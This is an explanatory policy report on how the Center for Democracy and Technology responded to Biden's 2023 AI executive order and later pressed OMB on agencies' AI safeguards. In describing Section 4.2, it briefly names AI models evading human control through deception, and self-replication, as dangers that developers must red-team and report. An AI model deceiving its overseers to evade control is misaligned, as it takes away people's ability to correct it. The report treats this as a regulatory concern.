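# The Center for Democracy and Technology's response to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and to its revocation

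## What the 2023 order did and what CDT wanted before it

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". It gave federal agencies many tasks, including collecting safety reports on the largest AI models and guarding against discrimination by software that helps decide who gets public benefits. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) had spent months telling the White House and Congress what it wanted from AI policy, and it welcomed the order on the day Biden signed it. CDT responded again when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

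CDT is a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, founded in 1994, that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. Its subjects include government surveillance, companies' handling of personal data, and the technology that schools and government programs use. Alexandra Reeve Givens, its president in 2023, was previously the founding executive director of a technology law institute at Georgetown, according to CDT's biography *Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023). Foundations provide part of its funding. The Packard Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* page lists general-support grants of $750,000 in 2023 and $1.2 million in 2025, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* page lists $900,000 over three years from 2026. According to the profile *Center for Democracy and Technology* on InfluenceWatch, a right-leaning website, technology companies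 also donate, with Amazon and Google among the largest donors. If so, CDT takes money from firms whose products it wants Congress to regulate, though in 2023 it supported mandatory audits of such firms' systems.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct how agencies use their existing powers, and it can invoke powers that Congress has granted by statute. It cannot create new law for private firms. Legally binding rules have to come from a statute or from a regulation that an agency issues under one. A later president can cancel an order by signing another. Agencies then no longer have to carry out its instructions, but any regulation they have already issued stands until they repeal it.

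Section 13 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set further limits. Agencies had to act within existing law and the money Congress appropriated, and nobody gained a right to enforce the order in court. If an agency's software wrongly rejected someone's benefits claim, that person might sue under an existing statute, but could not win by showing that the agency had skipped a step in the order.

A less obvious limit is that Section 3(a) defines "agency" to exclude the independent regulatory agencies, which include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Biden could only "encourage" these agencies to act. Summaries sometimes missed this distinction. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) wrote in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* that the order instructs the FTC to use its rulemaking authority, but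 the order only encourages the FTC to consider whether to do so. The exclusion matters to a group with CDT's interests because those regulators hold much of the government's power over consumer data, lending and unfair business practices.

### The order's main provisions

The order directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions in eight policy areas, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Section 4, on safety and security, contains 27 of the requirements with deadlines.

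**Reports from AI developers (Section 4.2).** This part affected private companies most directly. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

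Such abilities are hard to establish before a model exists, and the order paired the definition with a provisional numerical test. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power if a cluster had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center with fast internal connections. Running at that capacity, a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers who estimated that no model had yet crossed the training threshold and that OpenAI's GPT-4 fell just under it. The duty therefore initially affected companies' plans more than products already in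 use.

Companies had to report their training activities, who owned the finished model's parameters, and how they protected both from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, structured testing for flaws and dangerous behavior. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for such tests. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on a few named dangers, such as biological weapons and self-replication. Section 4.2 made these disclosures compulsory but did not let the government stop a training run or block a release.

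The same section required the Commerce Department to propose regulations under a second statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The regulations would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. They would not bind any company until the department made them final.

**Civil rights, consumers, patients and students (Sections 7 and 8).** Most of these tasks were reports, plans and guidance.

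| Section | Who had to act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Attorney General | Have the Civil Rights Division convene the heads of federal civil rights offices on discrimination by automated systems | January 28, 2024 |
| 7.1 | Attorney General | Report to the president on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, bail, police surveillance and predictive policing | October 29, 2024 |
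| 7.2 | Secretary of Health and Human Services | Publish a plan on states' and localities' use of automated systems in benefit programs, covering notice, unjust denials and appeals to a human | April 27, 2024 |
| 7.2 | Secretary of Agriculture | Issue guidance on automated systems to the officials who run its benefit programs | April 27, 2024 |
| 7.3 | Secretary of Housing and Urban Development | Issue guidance on tenant screening and on algorithmic advertising of housing and credit | April 27, 2024 |
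| 7.3 | Secretary of Labor | Publish guidance for federal contractors on nondiscrimination when they hire with AI | October 29, 2024 |
| 8 | Secretary of Health and Human Services | Create an AI task force, with a strategic plan due within a year of its creation | January 28, 2024 |
| 8 | Secretary of Health and Human Services | Establish a safety program to capture clinical errors caused by AI | October 29, 2024 |
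| 8 | Secretary of Education | Develop guidance on AI in education and a toolkit for education leaders | October 29, 2024 |

None of these tasks was itself a binding rule for anyone outside government. Guidance on tenant screening explains how the housing department interprets the Fair Housing Act, but the Act, not the guidance, binds landlords and screening companies. Section 7.3, on checking underwriting models for bias, came closest to creating new duties for lenders, but independent regulators held that power, and Biden could only encourage them to consider using it. Section 7.2 directed agencies to use their civil rights offices to prevent discrimination by AI in federal programs and benefits, but exempted their civil and criminal enforcement authorities.

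**Privacy (Section 9).** Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that guides how agencies manage their work, to examine the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers, except where they use it for national security. OMB also had 180 days to ask the public how agencies could improve their privacy impact assessments. NIST had a year to write guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical way of sharing facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about its individual members. The order gave these duties only to agencies and did not call on Congress to pass a privacy law. Biden had made that call in his 2022 and 2023 State of the Union addresses, as CDT and eight other groups noted in an August 2023 letter issued by the Center for American Progress (2023), a Washington think tank.

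Section 10, on the government's own use of AI, placed the order's firmest requirements on agencies. OMB had 150 days to issue guidance, and did so on March 28, 2024. Each agency then had 60 days to name a chief AI officer. The guidance also had to set minimum practices for AI uses that affect people's rights or safety. The Federal Register text lists these, "where appropriate": consulting the public, assessing data quality, testing for and reducing discrimination, telling people that AI is in use, monitoring systems after launch, and giving people human consideration and a remedy when AI contributes to a decision against them. OMB also had to issue annual instructions for agencies' use case inventories, the published lists of how they use AI. These inventories already had a statutory basis in the Advancing American AI Act.

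Section 10 affected companies only as suppliers to the government. Within 180 days of issuing its guidance, OMB had to develop a way to align agencies' AI contracts with it, so a firm selling software to an agency could expect new contract terms. The section also encouraged agencies to adopt AI and discouraged them from imposing blanket bans on generative AI. It did not apply to AI in national security systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum that his advisers had 270 days to draft.

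### CDT's positions in the months before

CDT focused much of its effort that autumn on Congress. In its October 27 newsletter, *AI Regulation Heats Up* (2023), CDT told readers to expect the order the following week, and most of the newsletter's AI news was about legislation.

The leading item was Givens's appearance on October 24 at a Senate AI Insight Forum, one of nine bipartisan discussions that the Senate AI Working Group hosted that fall. The forum was about innovation, and its guests included venture capitalists and the heads of AI companies. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted only three civil society organizations there: CDT, the NAACP and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute. In her written remarks, *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), Givens disputed the premise that protecting people from AI's harms slows innovation. She argued that a small business owner choosing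 an automated hiring tool cannot tell whether it discriminates, and so risks lawsuits and missed talent, and that common standards would give such buyers grounds for trust. The argument is reasonable, but she supported it with illustrations and gave no figures on how much distrust was holding back adoption.

Givens asked Congress for five things:

- mandatory audits or impact assessments, repeated after a system is in use, without letting companies certify themselves against vague standards
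- baseline protections for civil rights, privacy and data security, preferably through a comprehensive privacy law
- separate legislation for particular high-risk uses, including the biosecurity risks of the most advanced models and fraud with deepfake audio and video
- money and new mechanisms for responsible government use of AI, including systems that agencies buy
- research funding for ways to test AI systems and reduce their harms

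Only the fourth overlaps heavily with what Biden could order by himself.

A week earlier, CDT had signed a joint letter urging Congress to address the harms AI was already causing. Over 85 groups signed, according to the newsletter, and Givens gives the exact number as 87. Human Rights Watch (2023), which also signed, says the letter stressed threats to marginalized communities and asked lawmakers to include civil society and affected people in drafting any law.

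Givens (2023) told a House subcommittee in March that CDT had pressed Congress for strong privacy protections for over two decades. On October 17, Eric Null and Samir Jain of CDT wrote to the leaders of that committee. Their letter, *Consumer Privacy Should Be Featured at the Hearing* (2023), called a federal privacy law a "foundational pillar of AI governance". They wanted the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which the committee had approved in 2022 with support from both parties. They argued that developers often train models on personal data that people never knew had been collected, and that the bill's data minimization requirements would reduce the amount of such data by limiting collection to what a product or service needs.

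One of Null and Jain's examples calls for more than data minimization. Xerox found that workers who lived far from the office were more likely to quit, but it decided not to screen applicants by commuting time after realizing that long commutes went with poorer neighborhoods. An employer has ordinary reasons to hold an address, so a limit on collection would not have prevented this kind of screening. The bill's civil rights provisions and algorithmic impact assessments, which Null and Jain counted among its protections for AI, would have had to prevent it.

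CDT was also preparing to work directly with companies. On October 23 it announced an AI Governance Lab led by Miranda Bogen and Kevin Bankston, both of whom had worked at Meta. They told IAPP in *How the leaders of CDT's new AI lab* that they wanted to reduce bias and get companies to build in safety from the start of development. Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks* names the Ford Foundation, Open Society Foundations and Siegel Family Endowment as funders.

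CDT and its allies mainly asked Biden to use the order to make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding on the government. The White House science office had published the Blueprint in 2022, with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. In the August 3 letter from the Center for American Progress, nine groups asked Biden to apply the Blueprint to all agencies, contractors and grantees, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security. On September 5, over 60 groups repeated the request in a second letter, from the Center for American Progress (2023). A group of Democratic lawmakers made the same request on October 11, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2023).

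The US Chamber of Commerce opposed making the Blueprint binding. The Chamber's Jordan Crenshaw told Axios, in *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023), that doing so would not help American competitiveness. In the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023), Tom Quaadman added that the White House had written the Blueprint without adequate input and had itself called it a white paper, not government policy. His complaint about input contradicts the August letter, whose signers praised a year of consultation that included industry. He was right about the Blueprint's status, which the signers wanted Biden to change.

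Biden did part of what they had asked. He created the White House AI council that the August letter had suggested, and he told OMB to expand what agencies report about their AI uses. He did not make the Blueprint binding. Section 10 of the order listed it as one of two sources for OMB's minimum practices, and the signers of the Center for American Progress letter in September had already said that merely including it in OMB guidance would not be enough. The required practices did include much of the Blueprint's substance, such as notice, discrimination testing and human review. But for AI that agencies buy, OMB had to give only recommendations on applying the practices, and Section 10 put no duty on grantees. The order exempted national security systems from the practices but gave law enforcement agencies no general exemption. It also set no data minimization standards for federal agencies,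 which the signers had requested.

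## CDT's statement of October 30, 2023

Givens gave reporters a statement for CDT on the day Biden signed the order. *What To Know About The White House's Sweeping AI Directive* (Grande, 2023), published by the legal news service Law360, contains the longest published extracts. In them, Givens called the order a "remarkable, whole-of-government effort" to support responsible AI. She praised the scale of the work and the number of agencies involved, but did not single out any provision.

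She also found it notable that the administration had addressed both the emerging risks of the most advanced models and the ways AI already affects people's rights. Labor and civil rights groups had pressed the White House to take account of AI's existing harms, according to the Associated Press story *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). CDT had raised the same concern with Congress that month.

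Givens said the order's success would depend on implementation. She urged the administration to meet its deadlines and to make any guidance or mandates "sufficiently specific and actionable to drive meaningful change". This was sensible because many of the order's civil rights tasks were to issue guidance. An agency could publish a document on time that told landlords to avoid discriminatory software but didn't explain how to test for it.

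Givens's request depended on agencies having the staff and money to comply. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that they did. She told the McClatchy news service that it would "likely be a stretch to get all of this done" without dedicated funding from Congress. Givens had asked Congress for such funding six days earlier, but the extracts do not mention it.

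The quotes from the statement also contain no demand for binding rules, a privacy law or limits on police use of AI. Givens may have raised these subjects in parts of the statement that reporters didn't quote. But she or Jain spoke to at least five news outlets about the order, and none of their stories quotes CDT on policing or on Biden's decision not to make the Blueprint binding. CDT had pressed both points in the August letter it signed.

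### Praise before the full text

The statement's opening line exists in two versions. In *'Ambitious' plan to regulate AI is unveiled by Biden*, a McClatchy story in Mahoning Matters first published at 3:23 PM, Givens said the order "seems on track to represent" a remarkable effort. By the time Law360 published its article at 11:21 PM, the wording was "represents".

Between those two times, on Monday evening, the White House published the full text of the order, according to Digiday's *Biden's new executive order marks another inflection point for AI*. Until then, outside groups had a fact sheet that the White House had issued that morning. CDT linked to it in a post on X before the signing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2023), a privacy group in Washington, described the order's contents "according to a fact sheet".

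Givens therefore worded her first version as a forecast. CDT may have dropped the hedge after seeing the text, but this is a guess, because Grande does not say when Givens supplied the quotation. Even if it is right, CDT had only a few hours to read a document that FedScoop, a news site on government technology, put at 111 pages.

A fact sheet shows how many subjects a plan covers, but it is a poor basis for judging legal force, which in this order often depended on words such as "encourage" and "where appropriate". Access Now, a CDT ally, seems to have confused the announcement with the order. Its *White House Executive Order on AI* listed an appeal to Congress for a comprehensive privacy law among the order's most notable aspects, but Biden made that appeal when he announced the order, not in the order itself. Givens avoided this kind of mistake by staying general. Her praise is good evidence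 that CDT liked the plan's direction and breadth, but it is little evidence of CDT's view of any particular section.

The White House (2023) made the reaction look more uniform than it was. It listed CDT among the lawmakers, companies and groups that had "applauded" the order, but used the post on X as evidence rather than Givens's praise. In the post, CDT said the order was coming, called it "a new milestone" in the administration's efforts and linked to the fact sheet. This was weak evidence of applause, though the list did not misstate CDT's overall position, since Givens had spoken more warmly to reporters.

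Other entries showed less clear support for the order. Kent Walker of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said only that the company was reviewing the order and was confident its existing practices would fit. The list also quoted Tom Quaadman of the US Chamber of Commerce, who appreciated a few priorities such as attracting skilled workers. FedScoop counted the Chamber among three trade groups that had voiced several concerns about the order.

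### From the president's levers to Congress

Givens explained her approval to the Associated Press, telling Boak and O'Brien that the administration was "stepping up to use the levers it can control". She named guidance and standards that would shape how companies behave, and the example the government could set in its own use of AI.

In Marketplace's public radio report *Biden signs wide-ranging executive order on AI safeguards and regulations* (2023), she said that people who had recently applied for a job, a loan, housing or public benefits had done so in settings where AI was already in use. The government could influence such systems through the billions of dollars it spends on goods and services. A contractor selling a system to an agency would have to prove that the system met the new standards. A company that changed its product to win federal business might then sell the same version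 to everyone else.

This was the best argument in CDT's comments for expecting an order addressed to agencies to affect private companies. But Givens described the contractor standards as more settled than they were. The order gave OMB almost eleven months to develop a way to align contracts with its guidance. The standards would also have little effect on companies with no interest in federal customers. A firm that sells tenant screening reports to private landlords, for example, could ignore procurement terms.

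The call for Congress to act follows from these gaps. If the president can use only guidance, purchasing and example, he cannot make that screening firm audit its software, but Congress can. Jain told Digiday that an executive order is "by definition" somewhat limited and that it was important for Congress to act. Digiday gave the example of watermarking, which embeds a detectable signal in AI-generated content. The Commerce Department could write guidance on watermarking but could not require companies to follow any particular standard.

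Jain's quoted remark did not name a bill, but he was more specific at another Senate AI forum on November 8. According to CDT's *November Newsletter*, he said the best protection against AI-related privacy problems was a law that put the burden on the companies that collect and profit from data, instead of on individuals. Early that month, CDT and other civil society delegates to the UK's AI Safety Summit had also called for "regulatory action."

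Another reason to want a statute was that a later president could cancel the whole program. Neither Givens nor Jain mentioned this in the comments that reporters published, but Brookings' *How the AI executive order and OMB memo introduce accountability* warned of it within weeks of the signing.

### How other advocates reacted

Two more digital rights groups, Fight for the Future (2023) and Public Knowledge, responded on October 30. Like EPIC and Access Now, they shared many of CDT's aims.

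| Group | Judgment of the order | What it still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | A "remarkable" effort | Deadlines met, specific guidance, action by Congress |
| EPIC | A "landmark" action | A comprehensive privacy law and strong rules for AI that the government buys or funds |
| Access Now | A "true step forward" | The order's principles in statute, a privacy law, bans on some biometric recognition |
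| Public Knowledge | An "important first step" | A privacy law, stronger antitrust protections, an expert regulatory agency |
| Fight for the Future | A "positive step", but perhaps not much progress | Real limits on police use, and outright bans on AI decisions in hiring, firing, sentencing and military action |

CDT welcomed the order about as warmly as EPIC did, and its published requests were the least specific of the five. EPIC, Access Now and Public Knowledge all asked for a privacy law in their releases. CDT had wanted one for two decades, but oddly, none of its quoted comments on the order mentions it.

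EPIC also wanted conditions on federal grants that pay for AI, which the order had not imposed and Givens's remarks on contractors had not mentioned. The government funds a great deal of AI that it never uses itself, through grants to police departments, schools and state benefits agencies.

Police use of AI divided the groups most. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future called it a "gaping hole" in the order. She listed predictive policing, pretrial risk assessments and facial recognition among the most harmful uses of AI, and objected that the order's main response was to have agencies write reports. Fight for the Future also rejected best practices for automating decisions such as parole and sentencing, arguing that nobody should automate them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden official who had helped write the administration's AI principles, told Boak and O'Brien that law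 enforcement was also one of the hardest problems inside the government.

Seeley George was right about state and local police, who do most of the policing in the United States. The order provided for a federal report on AI in criminal justice but set no new limits on those police. She overstated the lack of safeguards at federal agencies such as the FBI, which could expect some new ones from OMB's minimum practices. CDT's emphasis on the government's own example makes sense for federal agencies, but it offers much less to someone a city police department has misidentified.

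Seeley George saw the same risk as Givens, saying the order would be "toothless" if agencies did the bare minimum. She would not call the order much of an advance until agencies had done better, as Givens asked them to.

### The objection that the order went too far

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, attacked the order as overregulation. In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, NetChoice vice president Carl Szabo called it a "back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy". He said that Biden should have looked at how to apply the many regulations that already governed AI, and that the order would keep new competitors out of the market.

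Szabo did not speak for a united industry, since Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to trade groups that welcomed the order (Axios, *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work*, 2023). His complaint about existing rules also overlooks much of the order's civil rights section, which came close to what he said Biden should have done by telling agencies to explain how existing laws, such as the Fair Housing Act, apply to automated decisions.

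Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a more careful case, telling McClatchy that agencies might read the order as permission to regulate AI aggressively "in ways that Congress has not yet authorized". He explained how this could happen in R Street's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*. He had no objection to agencies using NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks as a guide, but he feared that, with Congress doing nothing, they would gradually start treating it as a requirement. He also expected agencies to regulate indirectly through purchasing rules, and the FTC to take the order as an invitation to pursue AI companies. He approved of some of the order, especially its plan to make visas easier for skilled workers to get.

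Most of this was a prediction about how officials would behave, and the signed text weakens part of it, since Biden could only encourage the FTC to consider using its powers. Thierer's argument about the Defense Production Act was stronger, because there the order imposed a duty on private companies. He argued that Biden had stretched the statute to make AI developers notify the government and share test results. At a House hearing in March 2024 on "White House Overreach on AI", he testified that the order's language on discrimination and the FTC opened the door to a regulatory regime "without any express authority from Congress".

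CDT's comments that day imply an answer to Thierer, though they were not a reply to him. Givens described powers the president already had. Companies break no new law by ignoring federal guidance, and they can decline to sell to the government if they dislike its purchasing terms. If an agency turned guidance into a rule that no statute supported, the affected companies could challenge it in court.

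That answers the charge that guidance and purchasing terms are unlawful, but not Thierer's worry about their effect, because Givens wanted them to change how companies behave. Both expected federal purchasing to influence the private market in much the same way, but they disagreed about whether it should. Thierer thought the government should wait to see which problems developed and then deal with them one at a time, while Givens thought it should not wait any longer because people applying for jobs and housing were already dealing with these systems.

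Givens described the president's tools as guidance, standards and the government's own conduct. She left out the order's use of the Defense Production Act, the only part that placed an immediate legal demand on AI developers, and her published comments do not defend it.

Thierer and Givens both wanted Congress to legislate on AI. Thierer testified that the order was no substitute for a national framework, which he wanted Congress to model on its approach to the internet in the 1990s. Givens had asked the Senate for mandatory audits.

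## How CDT pressed for the order to be carried out, 2023 to 2024

On November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, OMB's director, Shalanda Young, published draft rules for agencies' own use of AI, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. CDT could now check whether the draft was as specific as Givens had requested. The public had until December 5 to comment, and OMB counted 208 submissions in its published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024). Young (2024) issued the final memo, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024.

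The memo covered independent regulators such as the FTC, which Biden's order had left out. OMB could include them because it also relied on two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, which define "agency" more broadly. The FTC had to follow the memo in its own use of AI, but not in how it regulated companies.

### How the memo worked

A federal agency that used software to recommend which disability claims to reject, for example, first had to decide whether the software was rights-impacting or safety-impacting. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or valuable government assets.

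OMB also listed 14 purposes for each category that agencies had to presume were covered. The rights list included deciding who was eligible for critical government services, so the agency would have to presume that its claims software was rights-impacting. The agency's chief AI officer could overturn that presumption after a documented risk assessment, but could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. If a caseworker made the final decision on claims, the officer might argue that the software's recommendation was only one factor among many and therefore not a "principal basis" for the decision.

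If the presumption stood, 15 minimum practices applied, nine of them to both categories. Before using the software, the agency had to write an impact assessment, test the software in realistic conditions and have the results reviewed by an office that had not helped develop it. During use, the agency had to monitor the software, reassess its risks at least once a year, deal with new risks, train the staff who operated it, decide which actions needed extra human oversight, and describe the software publicly in plain language.

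The other six practices applied only to rights-impacting AI. The agency had to:

- check whether the software worked significantly worse for some demographic groups, and correct harmful disparities
- consult the communities it affected
- keep monitoring it for discrimination
- notify people when its use led to a decision against them
- give them human consideration if they contested the result
- let people choose a human alternative where practicable

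Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. The draft had set August 1, but many commenters called that too soon. OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year for a particular use. A chief AI officer could also waive one or more practices without OMB's approval, after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

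Most agencies had to publish an annual use case inventory that marked rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses. They also had to publish a plan for complying with the memo and a summary of every waiver and overturned presumption, with the reasons. They did not have to publish their impact assessments or test results.

### What CDT asked for and what it got

CDT (2023) filed 24 pages of comments on the last day. It welcomed the parts of the draft that came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights but asked for many changes. In January 2024, CDT and eight other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Brennan Center for Justice and EPIC, issued a shorter list, *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum*.

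The joint list cites the group behind each request, and some of the boldest came from groups other than CDT. The ACLU wanted OMB to clarify that the memo covered law enforcement and immigration agencies, and EPIC wanted bans on uses such as emotion recognition. In its own comments, CDT proposed no bans but asked OMB to cover more immigration enforcement and AI bought with federal grants. CDT had mentioned neither in its published remarks on the day of the order.

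| Request | Final memo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that law enforcement and immigration agencies are covered | General definition of "agency" includes them, and the rights list names many of their uses, but there is no separate statement | Partly adopted |
| Reconsider the exceptions for national security systems and intelligence agencies | Exceptions kept | Refused |
| Define the exception for sensitive law enforcement information | No definition, but agencies must publish totals for uses they leave out of inventories | Partly adopted |
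| Publish waivers and the reasons for them | Public summary of each waiver, where law and policy allow | Largely adopted |
| Set a strong presumption against waivers | Same grounds for waivers as in the draft | Refused |
| Publish impact assessments | Agencies report to OMB on request | Refused |
| Set standards and quality checks for inventories | Plain-language entries required, with details left to later instructions | Partly adopted |
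| Apply the rules to federally funded programs | Agencies encouraged to consider the practices when awarding funds | Refused |

CDT cannot take sole credit for the changes, because several groups made each of the main requests and OMB did not say in its reply which commenters had persuaded it.

CDT argued that the waiver rules in OMB's draft gave agencies an incentive to skip the safeguards, and it wanted stricter rules modeled on two examples from administrative law. Courts let agencies bypass the usual steps for making a regulation when they have "good cause", but reject bare claims of an emergency or appeals to an agency's own efficiency goals. The Federal Communications Commission can excuse telephone companies from a rule only if they meet three tests set by statute. CDT asked OMB to allow waivers covering groups of similar systems only in extraordinary circumstances, and to report annually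 on whether agencies were granting waivers properly. The joint list also called for time limits on waivers and for some practices that no one could waive.

OMB responded mostly by requiring more transparency. Under the draft, a waiver would have lasted as long as the agency used the AI, with a reassessment only if conditions changed significantly. The final memo required the agency's chief AI officer to confirm each waiver every year and the agency to publish the justification for it. But OMB did not tighten the grounds for granting a waiver, and it slightly loosened the rule for groups of systems. The draft required a risk assessment that considered each system individually, while the final memo also accepted one that considered all possible systems in the group.

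Suppose that testing the disability software for racial disparities would delay decisions by several months. The chief AI officer could call the delay an unacceptable impediment and waive the test. CDT's proposal would not have allowed a waiver just so the agency could work faster, but M-24-10 might have, provided the agency defended its reason in public. Civil rights law would still have applied, but a claimant who read the summary could not have used the impact assessment to check the agency's reasoning. The Brennan Center (2024) made a related criticism the day OMB issued the memo, noting that nobody outside the government would review these decisions.

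OMB said it did not require agencies to publish more of their AI documentation because existing laws and policies already limited the release of some information, such as classified or personal information. That is a good reason to redact parts of an impact assessment, but a weak one to withhold all of it. Federal law already requires agencies to publish privacy impact assessments, as CDT pointed out to OMB the following month.

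OMB had a better answer on national security, because Section 10 of the order excluded national security systems and OMB could not overrule the president. OMB also noted that federal law limits which systems agencies can classify as national security systems. These points did not resolve the groups' concern about systems that agencies use for both national security and ordinary purposes such as immigration. The ACLU warned that the separate exception for sensitive law enforcement information could undermine the memo as well.

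CDT feared that the draft did not clearly cover the use of license plate readers, face recognition and DNA testing by Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which investigates civil as well as criminal violations. OMB's final rights list named all three technologies in "law enforcement contexts" and added forecasts of people's migration. The list did not specify whether civil immigration cases counted as law enforcement.

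CDT had only limited success on surveillance in public housing. Local housing authorities had used federal safety grants to buy cameras, many with face recognition, and then used them to catch tenants breaking their leases. CDT asked OMB to cover such surveillance, and OMB added the monitoring of public housing tenants to the rights list. But the memo bound only federal agencies, and OMB refused to extend it to grants, so a local authority that bought the same cameras with federal money would still not have had to follow the minimum practices.

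CDT supported its complaints about inventories with a Stanford review of 220 agencies, which found that three in four of those that might have had to publish an inventory had not done so. Some published entries were almost useless. The National Institutes of Health described one system only as "Protection of Windows and Mac endpoints from Cyberthreats". CDT wanted each entry to explain what data the system used, what it predicted or decided, and how the agency would measure its success. It also proposed required fields, automated checks and a public list of agencies that had not submitted inventories, but OMB included none of these in the memo.

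CDT had more success with a less prominent request, that agencies compare AI with other ways of doing the same job. Under the draft, agencies that could not measure AI's benefits had to show that it was "a good fit." The final memo required them to show that it was better suited than the alternatives. That could matter for an agency choosing between new software and more caseworkers, but agencies that could quantify the benefits did not have to make the comparison.

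### Rules for buying AI

M-24-10 covered AI that agencies bought as well as AI they built, but it only recommended what to put in their contracts. OMB asked for separate advice on purchasing, and CDT (2024) replied on April 29 with proposals taken mostly from its own report on federal procurement.

CDT proposed a standard questionnaire on responsible AI for companies that wanted to sell to the government, and legal review of every contract involving AI. Agencies would test products before choosing a supplier and could hire separate auditors to check its claims. CDT also wanted suppliers to provide test results for different demographic groups and for individual test questions, because an average score can hide the errors that matter most to an agency. A supplier that claimed its text generator protected privacy would have to explain how it had measured this, for instance by giving the model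 the start of a passage from its training data and counting how often it reproduced the rest.

CDT also warned in its comments that agencies could shut out smaller companies with equally suitable products by requiring a model of a certain size. It wanted agencies to put competition ahead of price in some contract decisions, which would sometimes have meant paying more.

OMB issued its procurement memo, M-24-18, that autumn. In a later letter, a coalition led by the ACLU (2025) credited the memo with codifying many of the practices in M-24-10. It gave agencies a way to use the purchasing power that Givens had described when Biden signed the order. Some private lawyers expected federal standards to spread. Kirk Nahra of the law firm WilmerHale told Andrews, in *The White House AI executive order*, that he warned clients to expect regulators to borrow from the rules the government set for itself.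 His advice suggests that companies had reason to pay attention, but it doesn't show that any had changed a product.

### The first anniversary

In October 2024 Biden issued the national security memorandum that the order had called for. OMB had pointed to this document when it rejected the groups' argument that M-24-10 should cover national security systems. Andrews reports that CDT, in a statement for the order's anniversary, argued that the memorandum and its accompanying framework did not require enough transparency or independent oversight where human rights were at stake.

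CDT still praised the order for guiding agencies on issues such as employment and housing. Givens said that "we're still at the beginning" of AI governance and called for "durable" rules in the public and private sectors. Durability mattered because the presidential election was days away and Trump had promised to cancel the order.

The White House gave a more triumphant account in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), declaring that agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the first year, more than 100 in all. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, supported part of this claim. It checked 13 requirements on AI management and staffing that were due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) cites that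 audit but adds that outside researchers had found it harder to verify the government's progress.

Their Stanford study looked through information public by October 20, 2024, for evidence that 266 agencies had met three later duties. Only 80 agencies (30%) had publicly named a chief AI officer, and 55 had published either a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI covered by the memo.

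These totals understate agencies' compliance, because the 266 include many bureaus that relied on their parent department's officer or plan. Of 35 large agencies, 33 had named an officer and 30 had published a plan or statement. That was much better than under a 2019 executive order on AI, when only five of 40 agencies had published the required plans.

However, the study casts doubt on the White House's claim that everything happened on time. Five of the 24 largest agencies published their compliance plans late. That deadline came from OMB's memo rather than the order, so the claim may be accurate if the White House counted only actions listed in the order.

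The study also shows how little capacity some agencies had. Of the 80 chief AI officers, 71 also held another senior job. About two-thirds of agencies had not specifically requested money for AI in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department, which sought $435 million, agencies that requested funds for their chief AI officers asked for $270,000 on average. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded". These findings support Helen Toner's doubt, expressed a year earlier, that agencies could do all this work without dedicated money from Congress.

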